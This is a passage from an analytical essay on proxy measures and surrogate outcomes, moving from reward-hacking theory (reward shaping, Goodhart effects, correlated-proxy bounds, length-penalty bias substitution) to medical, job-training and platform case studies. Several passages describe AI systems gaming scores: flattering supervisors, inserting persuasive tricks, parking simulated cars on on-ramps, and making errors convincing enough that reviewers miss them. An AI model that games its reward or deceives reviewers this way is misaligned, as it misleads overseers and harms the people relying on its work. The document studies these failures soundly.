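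Finally, researchers can report a range instead of a single estimate. Athey and colleagues show that when either surrogacy or comparability is missing, the data are consistent with an effect of any size if the outcome can take any value. If the outcome can only be 0 or 1, such as being in work or not, the data limit the range, but it can still be wide. In their job-training application, the experiment put the effect on employment at 0.064. The range was −0.186 to 0.124 without surrogacy and −0.076 to 0.194 without comparability, so in both cases the effect could have been positive or negative.

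Narrower ranges require a limit on how badly the assumption fails. Suppose the developer in the bypass example trusts the archive for the unchanged advisor and assumes that, at any given score, the changed advisor's plans do better or worse by at most $c$. The true effect then lies between $0.2 - c$ and $0.2 + c$. Sensitivity analysis varies $c$ to see when the conclusion changes, and here the gain is certain only if $c$ is below 0.2. Setting $c$ to 0.5, the actual hidden harm, gives a range from −0.3 to 0.7. The developer can't test the choice of $c$, because that would require long-term outcomes from the changed advisor.

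## What happens to the link when a system is trained on the measure

Training rewards the business advisor for every high score, including those that come from supervisors' mistakes. An ideal step score would avoid this problem, and reinforcement-learning theory shows how bad the results can be when real scores are not ideal.

### A step score that needs no foresight

For the advisor, the state $s$ is everything it has written and decided so far. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected long-term outcome from that state if the advisor makes the best possible choices from then on. The ideal score for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. On average, the best available step scores 0, and any other step scores below 0 by the amount it lowers the expected outcome. An advisor that always takes the highest-scoring next step, without considering later steps, therefore gets the best achievable outcome.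 Scores like these would justify training a system on immediate approval alone, because they already account for each step's long-term effects.

Supervisors are more likely to judge a step by what the present advisor would make of it than by what an ideal advisor would, and this can change which step scores higher. Suppose an advisor prepares a launch plan in two steps. It starts from either an old template or new customer research, then analyses what it has. The template leads to success 80% of the time, whatever the analysis. Research leads to certain success if the analysis is right and certain failure if it is wrong. Each opening step is scored by how much it changes the chance of success. For an ideal advisor, research scores 0 and the template scores −0.2. But the present advisor gets the analysis right only half the time and picks each opening equally often. Its chance of success is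 0.65 at the start, 0.5 after choosing research and 0.8 after choosing the template. Research therefore scores −0.15 and the template +0.15, so a short-sighted advisor, which considers only the score for the current step, picks the template.

Training on the total over both steps corrects this. Research followed by a right analysis earns −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35, while the template earns 0.15 + 0 = 0.15. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this works whichever policy is used to calculate the chances of success, since the total equals, on average, the final outcome minus a constant. They also prove that training can go wrong if developers reward the chance of success rather than the change in it. In the example, the template would then earn 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and research 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. It therefore matters whether supervisors rate how promising a plan looks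 after each step or how much the step improved it.

### Reward shaping and the missing true reward

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that developers can reward progress even with a poor idea of the true values. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any rating of states, however inaccurate. For each step from $s$ to $s'$, the developer adds a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the true reward. The bonuses can speed up learning, but they do not change which policy is best. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps:

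$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate ratings cancel. If the developer sets the rating of every finished plan to 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the advisor did, so the advisor later loses anything it gains by impressing the supervisor partway through. For example, with $\gamma = 1$ and a starting rating of 2, an honest plan that the supervisor rates at 5 and then 4 earns +3, −1 and −4, for a total of −2. A flashy plan rated at 9 both times earns +7, 0 and −9, which also totals −2.

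Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea by noting that if the bonuses around a loop of states added up to more than zero, the system could go round it forever instead of doing its task. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975, and Ng, Harada and Russell added a partial converse, that bonuses of this form are the only additive ones that preserve the best policy.

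The theorem requires the true reward to be part of the objective, but the developer cannot include a reward for an outcome that is never observed, so only the bonuses remain. If finished plans are rated 0, every policy earns the same total, and the advisor has nothing to learn from. If the developer instead keeps the supervisor's rating of the finished plan, the total (with $\gamma = 1$) is $\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$, and training maximises the supervisor's final opinion. The advisor then gains by flattering the supervisor at the end, though still not midway.

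### How small errors build up

Suppose the supervisors' estimates of state values are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, and the advisor always takes the step that looks best according to them. At a single choice, they may underrate the best next state by $\varepsilon$ and overrate a worse one by $\varepsilon$, which costs up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The advisor can make the same mistake at every later step, so the possible loss is

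$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee (1994) derived this bound in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly improving on a result by Bertsekas. They meant it as reassurance that small errors in estimated values cannot cause arbitrarily bad performance. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198 times the error, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a bound of 1.98. When values lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the supervisors' estimates would have to be accurate to within about 0.0005 everywhere.

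This bound is a worst case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* describes it as pessimistic but finite, and the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* say that it is quite likely loose. The full loss occurs only if the errors favour the wrong choice at every step. That would hardly ever happen if errors were random and the advisor chose at random, but an advisor that picks the best-looking option will tend to pick options that supervisors have overrated. The bound also requires $\varepsilon$ to cover every state, including those that no earlier plan reached. Supervisors can measure their average error on an archive of old plans, but that average is a poor guide to their largest error on new ones.

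### Goodhart's law as a result of selection

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Selection alone causes part of this effect. Suppose scores and outcomes are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. A developer has the advisor write 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that plan's score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its outcome is only 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Its high score comes partly from quality and partly from supervisor error in its favor, and only the quality improves the outcome. About one in twelve plans selected this way has a below-average outcome. Selection still improves outcomes here, and choosing from more plans improves them further. With 10,000 plans, the selected plan averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean on score and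 1.93 on outcome.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose one plan in a thousand contains a persuasive trick that adds ten standard deviations to its score and nothing to its quality. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans, usually none of them contains the trick, and the average gain in the outcome is 1.14. With 1,000 plans, at least one contains the trick about 63% of the time. A plan with the trick always scores highest, so the average gain falls to 0.68.

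An error with a heavy tail has no largest trick. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, so a wider search keeps finding bigger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out the consequences in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as $S = Y + X$, where $X$ is the error. If $X$ is independent of $Y$ and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of $Y$, then

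$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S \geq t\,] = \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Plans above a very high threshold are then no better than average plans, because nearly all of them got there through error.

The usual penalty for straying from the starting model does not necessarily prevent training from raising the score without improving the outcome. Developers usually measure how far a new policy $\pi$ is from the starting policy $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's outputs. Suppose one output in a billion from the starting model scores above 1,000, and training raises this to one in a thousand. The average score rises by about 1 or more, but the KL divergence is only 0.013, and the other 999 outputs in 1,000 are distributed as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily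 high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the outcome is light-tailed, these policies leave it almost unchanged. They prove only that such policies exist, not that training will find one.

Very high scores can also remain a sign of good outcomes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected outcome without limit. By the same reasoning as in the heavy-tailed case, if quality is heavy-tailed and errors are not, nearly all extreme scores reflect high quality rather than error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so this might apply to a business advisor if the scoring scale extends far enough to distinguish exceptional plans. Capping the scale limits the harm from any single error, but it also removes the incentive to pursue very large gains and avoid very large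 losses.

The evidence on which case applies is mixed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random sequences and another 16,000 written by a language model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But researchers have measured over-optimisation in practice, which could not happen if tails were light and errors were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, a little dependence is enough to cause over-optimisation. Quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Supervisors score plans perfectly when quality is below −1 or above 1, but between these values their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality, yet about 97% of the plans that score above 3 have a quality between −1 and 1. As the threshold rises, the average quality of plans above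 it never exceeds 1, whereas it would rise without limit if errors were normal and independent of quality.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where more training starts to do harm, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. Their premise is hard to dispute when outcomes are unobserved, because the turning point depends on errors in extreme cases, and an archive of ordinary plans contains few of those. A developer who can take audit samples during training may detect the turning point soon after passing it, but if the outcome is a ten-year return, the audit would come far too late.

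### A correlation that holds only for the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. A surrogate must first be reasonable, which means that its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive in the situations that the starting policy $\pi_0$ produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ trained on the surrogate does worse than the starting policy:

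$$\operatorname{corr}_{\pi_0}(S, Y) = r > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y].$$

The first condition excludes measures that were poor from the start, and the second excludes training whose results only fall short of expectations. Unlike the surrogate paradox, which concerns any intervention, the definition covers only policies that developers have optimised for the surrogate.

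The main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the surrogate is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But a policy trained on average speed learned to park its cars on the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left everyone behind the parked cars waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp, so data on human driving could not have shown that doing so can raise average speed while increasing total commuting time.

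Laidlaw and colleagues then derive how much change is safe. Let $w$ be how many times as often the trained policy reaches a given situation and action as the starting policy did, and let $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w - 1]$ measure the overall change. With $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_Y$ for the standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y]}{\sigma_Y} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[S]}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

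Suppose $r = 0.5$ and training raises the average score by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1.1, the outcome improves by at least 0.18 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −1.46, so the outcome may have got much worse. No policy can raise the score by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and with $r = 0.5$ the inequality guarantees improvement only for policies that achieve at least 87% of this maximum. With $r = 0.9$, 44% is enough. The inequality suggests training on the score minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_S\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker.

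The $\chi^2$ penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in how it treats rare behaviour. Suppose training raises a type of plan from 0.1% of the starting advisor's output to 10%. The KL divergence is about 0.37 and $\chi^2$ is about 9.8. If the type had started at 0.001%, the KL divergence would be about 0.83, but $\chi^2$ would be about 1,000. The $\chi^2$ penalty therefore strongly discourages behaviour that the starting advisor almost never showed, which is where the old correlation is least informative.

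It also counts the situations a policy leads to, as well as the actions it takes in them. In a simulator of diabetes treatment where the surrogate gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions similar to the starting policy's, but the patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward in three simulators (higher is better, and the units differ between rows).

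| Simulator | Starting policy | Surrogate, no penalty | Surrogate, KL penalty on actions | Surrogate, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three simulators. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward. In pandemic control, where the surrogate left out the political cost of restrictions, it achieved only about a tenth. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to identify. A developer who can't observe outcomes would have to set the strength from the formula, which requires estimating $r$ from old plans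 with known results, or guessing it if there are no such plans.

### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often adjust a score to remove a known bias, for example by subtracting points for length when supervisors overrate long plans. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can redirect training towards another bias. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of a reward model, with penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The penalties shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without a length penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

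Testing on existing answers would not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the answers on which developers test a corrected score (the audit distribution) from the answers the model produces after training on that score. They prove that results on the audit distribution can be identical whether a correction succeeds, replaces one bias with another, or overcorrects and makes outcomes worse. This is true even if the developer knows the true reward for every answer tested. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it with another.

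Their remedy is to train or select with the corrected score, examine the resulting answers, and track several possible biases at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. The business advisor's developer could do part of this without waiting for returns, by counting how often new plans use confident wording. But the developer would still need outcomes from the new plans to tell whether the extra confidence did any harm.

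### When outcomes are visible, do step labels help?

Some theoretical work compares process-based and outcome-based feedback directly, but mostly under the assumption that the labels are correct. Its results therefore show how much information each signal carries, not whether a supervisor's opinion tracks the outcome.

In the main result by Jia and colleagues, the process-based learner sees the true reward for every step, and the outcome-based learner sees the same steps but only the sum of their rewards. The sums can still reveal the value of individual steps when different plans share them. If steps A and B together earn 5 and steps A and C together earn 3, then B is worth 2 more than C. The outcome-based learner finds step rewards whose sums best fit the data, and can then use any method designed for step rewards. With $H$ steps and $n$ records, the error in the estimated value of a new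 policy is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old policy take any given action in any given state. To keep this bound the same for twice as many steps takes eight times as many records if $C$ stays fixed. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome-based feedback is no harder statistically than process-based feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

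$C$ compares single steps instead of whole sequences. A new policy that makes each of 100 steps 1.1 times as likely can make the whole sequence nearly 14,000 times as likely. In text generation, though, the state usually includes everything written so far. Jia and colleagues note that comparing single steps then amounts to comparing whole sequences, which largely removes the advantage.

*The Critical Horizon* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for long chains. The outcome-based learner sees every step and whether the final result was a success, and tries to work out whether a particular early step was good. Each later step blurs the evidence. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how clearly a good and a bad version of the step differ immediately afterwards, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of this difference that survives each later step. After $k$ more steps, at most $\eta^k\Delta^2$ is left, and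 the number of outcomes needed to detect it grows like $1/(\eta^k\Delta^2)$. With $n$ outcomes, a learner can therefore assess steps at most about

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end. For $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, this is about 110 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven. A company that has seen the results of only 100 launches could look back about 22 steps. If $\eta$ is 0.7, even a million outcomes reach back only 32 steps. Running many continuations from the same point helps little, because their results are correlated.

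The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In the setting of *The Critical Horizon*, the coverage ratio $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the bound by Jia and colleagues also allows exponential data requirements. *The Deterministic Horizon (2026)* finds a smaller gap for a learner that must locate errors among $H$ steps from the final answer alone. Outcome-based feedback then needs about $H/\ln H$ times as many examples, which is 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100.

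Correct step labels avoid the loss of signal, but developers still have to combine them properly. *The Critical Horizon* points out that a chain of 100 steps, each right 99% of the time, has 99 correct steps on average, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the result, training on the number of correct steps optimizes the wrong quantity.

### Paying for agreement when the truth is hidden

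*Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) drops the assumption that anyone can label the work correctly. An analyst writes a report that is either right or wrong, and careful work makes it more likely to be right. Reviewers with their own information then revise it. With outcome pay, the employer sees the truth and the final report, and pays a bonus if they match. With process pay, the employer sees the first and final reports but never the truth, and pays if the reviewers agree with the analyst in the end.

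Let $p$ be the probability that a correct first report is still correct after review, and $q$ the probability that review repairs a mistaken one. If careful work raises the analyst's accuracy by $\delta$, it raises the chance of a bonus by

$$\delta\,(p - q)\ \text{under outcome pay}, \qquad \delta\,(p + q - 1)\ \text{under process pay}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that reviewers approve correct work and $q$ the probability that they correct a mistake. When rewarding agreement with reviewers and rewarding a correct final report both give a positive incentive for careful work, the incentive from rewarding agreement is at least as strong exactly when $q \geq \tfrac12$. Suppose $p = 0.95$, $q = 0.7$, and careful work raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8. The chance that the final report is correct rises only from 0.85 to 0.90, because reviewers would have caught most of the mistakes anyway. The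 chance of agreement rises from 0.69 to 0.82. If reviewers approve everything, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and rewarding agreement gives no incentive for careful work.

This is a rare theoretical case where feedback without outcomes works better than feedback with them. But Ye assumes that the analyst's effort affects only the accuracy of the first report, not how reviewers treat a wrong report. Training an AI system on agreement can break this assumption, because it rewards the system for wrong reports that reviewers accept. Suppose the system's accuracy stays at 0.6, but it learns to make its mistakes so convincing that reviewers fix only 10% of them. Agreement then rises from 0.69 to 0.93, above the 0.82 that careful work would produce, while the chance that the final report is correct falls from 0.85 to 0.61.

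## Surrogates checked against later results in medicine, job training and online platforms

The theory describes many ways a surrogate can fail, but we can only learn how often these failures happen from cases in which people relied on a short-term measure and researchers later recorded the outcome. Medicine has the most such cases, and the most famous is a drug trial from the 1980s.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

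At that time, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year. About half of these deaths were sudden, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, and doctors presumed that a disturbed heart rhythm caused them. Many survivors had extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) links such rhythms to an almost fourfold risk of cardiac death. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic rhythms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Nobody had yet tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

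The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up CAST to find out. A pilot study of 500 patients had shown that such a trial was feasible but was too small to detect an effect on deaths. In June 1987, 27 centres began enrolling patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, with at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Before randomisation, doctors tried the drugs openly on each patient and used a portable heart recorder to check whether the extra beats had subsided. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counts 2,309 patients who had entered this stage by 30 March 1989. One of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo in the main trial, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone being compared.

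| Encainide and flecainide | Active drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests, preliminary count | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, preliminary count | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989, after following patients for ten months on average. By the final count, the drugs had caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. One year after randomisation, 90% of patients on active drugs and 95% of those on placebo were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The investigators continued testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths.

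The drugs also caused harm beyond deaths from the abnormal rhythms they were meant to prevent. Seventeen patients on encainide or flecainide died of other heart problems, compared with five on placebo, and the investigators could not explain why. Fleming and DeMets list several plausible reasons. For surrogates in general, they put the most stress on a treatment's ability to affect the outcome by an unintended route, the bypass that produces the surrogate paradox.

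Without a placebo group, CAST could also have made suppressing extra beats appear to save lives. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death than patients whose beats resisted the drugs. The patients who responded easily also had stronger hearts and less history of heart failure. Their risk was still 34% lower after adjustment for these recorded differences, so the adjustment would not have revealed that the drugs were killing people.

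Doctors may later have drawn too broad a lesson from the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended its result from recent heart-attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. The comparability condition applies as much to findings of harm as to findings of benefit.

### One surrogate, several kinds of treatment

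Fleming and DeMets collected similar cases. Quinidine increased the share of patients who still had a normal heart rhythm a year after treatment for atrial fibrillation from 25% to 50%, but in a pooled analysis of six trials it raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%. Milrinone improved the heart's output and patients' capacity for exercise, but a later trial found 29% mortality on the drug and 23% on placebo.

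The effect of lowering cholesterol on mortality has depended on the treatment, so results from one kind of treatment were a poor guide to another. In 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and older drugs, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, which left total mortality 1% higher. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. The earlier trials gave no reason to expect that reduction in total mortality, and using the simvastatin result to judge the older treatments would have overrated them.

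Fleming and DeMets chose these examples as warnings, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. Cancer research offers a better estimate because reviewers there have gathered whole sets of validation studies.

### Tumour measures and survival

Cancer trials often report whether tumours shrank, or how long patients lived before the disease progressed, instead of how long they lived overall. In *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*, Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015) searched for every study that had measured how closely treatment effects on such surrogates correlated with treatment effects on survival across trials. They found 36 articles with 65 correlations, of which 34 were low (0.7 or less), 16 were medium and 15 were high (0.85 or more). At a correlation of 0.7, effects on the surrogate account for 49% of the variation in effects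 on survival.

The data were also incomplete. Only five of the 36 articles tried to include unpublished trials, and those five included 352 of the 684 eligible trials. If researchers are less likely to publish trials in which a promising tumour response did not lead to better later outcomes, the true correlations are even lower.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Haslam and colleagues examined 78 validation studies and concluded that most cancer surrogates had a low or modest correlation with survival, as Roviello describes in *To surrogate or not surrogate*. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) covered 63 studies in 20 types of cancer. It found that tumour response predicted survival less well, and less consistently, than it predicted the time to progression. One would expect this if errors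 accumulate between an early measure and a late one.

Some surrogates track later results much more closely. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* reanalysed data on 15,071 lung cancer patients from 60 trials. Among patients who had chemotherapy in addition to surgery, the time until relapse or death had a squared correlation of 0.83 with survival. But that correlation is across individual patients. In *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) also argue that researchers must validate such a measure separately for each disease and each treatment.

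A single disagreement between surrogate and outcome proves little, because deaths are rarer than early signs of disease and so harder to compare. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials with a surrogate designed to be valid. The trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but an effect on deaths only 37% of the time, so many of them would have seemed to refute a valid surrogate.

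### What happened after accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant a drug accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. These trials therefore also test surrogates that experts had already judged good enough to act on.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed up the 46 accelerated approvals granted for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, while 10 had been withdrawn and seven were still unresolved. Over a longer period, 21 of 48 conversions relied on progression-free survival, which is also a surrogate.

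*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites an older review that counted more strictly and found a lower figure, with only 14% of cancer drugs approved on surrogates going on to show longer survival. Some drugs without a demonstrated benefit are still useful. Confirmatory trials are sometimes small or unfinished, and control patients often switch to the new drug when their disease progresses, which hides part of its effect on survival.

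A high correlation in past trials did not guarantee a benefit either. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* identified 34 uses of cancer drugs for which later evidence documented no survival benefit. Researchers had published correlation studies for the surrogates behind 23 of these uses, and six of the 23 had a correlation of 0.85 or more. These six cases show that highly correlated surrogates can fail, but not how often, because the paper did not select the uses at random.

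### Recommended care and hospital death rates

Hospital quality scores resemble process-based feedback more closely than tumour measures do, because assessors check whether staff took the recommended steps, not how the patient fared. *Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Bradley et al., 2006) compared such scores with death rates at 962 US hospitals. The steps for heart-attack patients included aspirin and beta-blockers on arrival and at discharge, advice to quit smoking, and prompt treatment to reopen the blocked artery. Together, the scores explained 6% of the variation between hospitals in 30-day death rates after adjustment for how ill the patients were, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.

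Yet the steps were sound. Randomised trials had shown, for example, that beta-blockers save lives after a heart attack. An effective step can still explain little of the difference in death rates between hospitals if most hospitals already take it. Suppose a treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by 3 percentage points, and the share of patients who receive it varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 points. Differences in its use then produce a standard deviation of 0.3 points in death rates. If death rates have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, differences in its use explain $(0.3/1.2)^2$, or about 6%, of the variation. The other 94% comes from factors the checklist leaves out, such as how quickly nurses notice that a patient is getting worse.

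In CAST, the extra beats were strongly associated with death, but suppressing them killed people. The hospital scores had the opposite problem, because they recorded treatments that work but were weakly associated with death. For the business advisor, a low correlation between supervisors' scores and returns would show that the scores are poor predictors of which plans will succeed, but it would not prove that the scored steps are useless.

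In *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates*, Werner and Bradlow (2006) later compared death rates across 3,657 hospitals ranked by their scores. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of scores had a 30-day death rate only 0.6 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th percentile.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, also tried paying hospitals for good scores, which comes closer to training on them. In a demonstration that began in 2003, volunteer hospitals could earn bonuses that depended largely on process measures. *Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement* (Lindenauer et al., 2007) found that over two years, these hospitals' scores rose by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than those of hospitals that only published their results. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay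 for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha et al., 2012) found that after six years, the 30-day death rate was 11.82% in the 252 participating hospitals and 11.74% in 3,363 others.

The scored steps may have worked as well as they did in the earlier trials, but the hospitals had too little room left to improve for the benefit to show. If the steps lower a patient's risk of death by 3 percentage points, as in the example above, then carrying them out for an extra 4% of patients would lower the death rate by only 0.12 points. The study could not have detected such a small gain, because the confidence interval for the difference in death rates ran from 0.30 points in favour of the paid hospitals to 0.46 points against them. The data therefore don't establish that the hospitals learned to satisfy the checklist without helping patients.

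### Nine years of job training from eighteen months of data

The surrogates so far were single measures or checklists that experts had chosen. Athey and colleagues tested whether a surrogate index, which combines short-term measures using weights estimated from older data, could do better. They used data from Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed their employment and earnings for 36 quarters, or nine years.

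Athey and colleagues hid the later outcomes in Riverside. They also hid who had received the programme among 13,725 people in GAIN trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They used data from these three places to learn how employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters predict a person's nine-year average. They then predicted this average for people in Riverside and estimated the programme's effect as the difference between the treatment and control groups' mean predictions. The table compares this with a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will persist.

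| Quarters of data | Employment, early effect assumed to persist | Employment, surrogate index | Quarterly earnings, early effect assumed to persist | Quarterly earnings, surrogate index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | $261 | $155 |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | $354 | $249 |
| Actual effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 points | 6.4 points | $249 | $249 |

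With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 percentage points of the true effect on employment and within $10 of the true effect on earnings. The simpler method's estimate for employment was almost twice the true effect, because the programme's effect faded over the years. That method needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the truth. The index's standard errors were also about 35% smaller than those of estimates based on the real outcomes.

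Part of this success was guaranteed because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already known. But the index was also close for the remaining 30 quarters, predicting an average effect on employment of 5.0 points when the actual effect was 5.3.

The choice of six quarters is more of a problem. With one quarter, the index missed five-sixths of the effect on employment, and a researcher without the true answer would have had no benchmark for detecting this. The estimates do settle down after six quarters, which gives some guidance. Athey and colleagues could also test the surrogacy condition directly by bringing back the hidden data. People in the programme still did 5.2 points better than one quarter's surrogates implied, but with six quarters the gap was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

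The comparability condition failed the same kind of test. With six quarters of surrogates, employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than the other places would suggest, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. This did little harm to the estimated effect because a gap of this kind largely cancels out. If the index is 1.1 points too high for everyone in Riverside, it is too high by the same amount in the programme and control groups, so the difference between them stays correct. Only a gap that varies with the surrogates distorts the estimated effect. A developer could therefore use an archive in which all plans earned somewhat higher returns than today's, but the estimate would be distorted if an extra point on the score added more to returns then than it does now.

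### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Online platforms can check surrogates against far more experiments than a welfare office could run. The largest platforms run 10,000 or more randomised experiments a year, in which some users see a new version of the service and others keep the old one. Most of these experiments last from a few days to three months. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 new versions, to see whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days.

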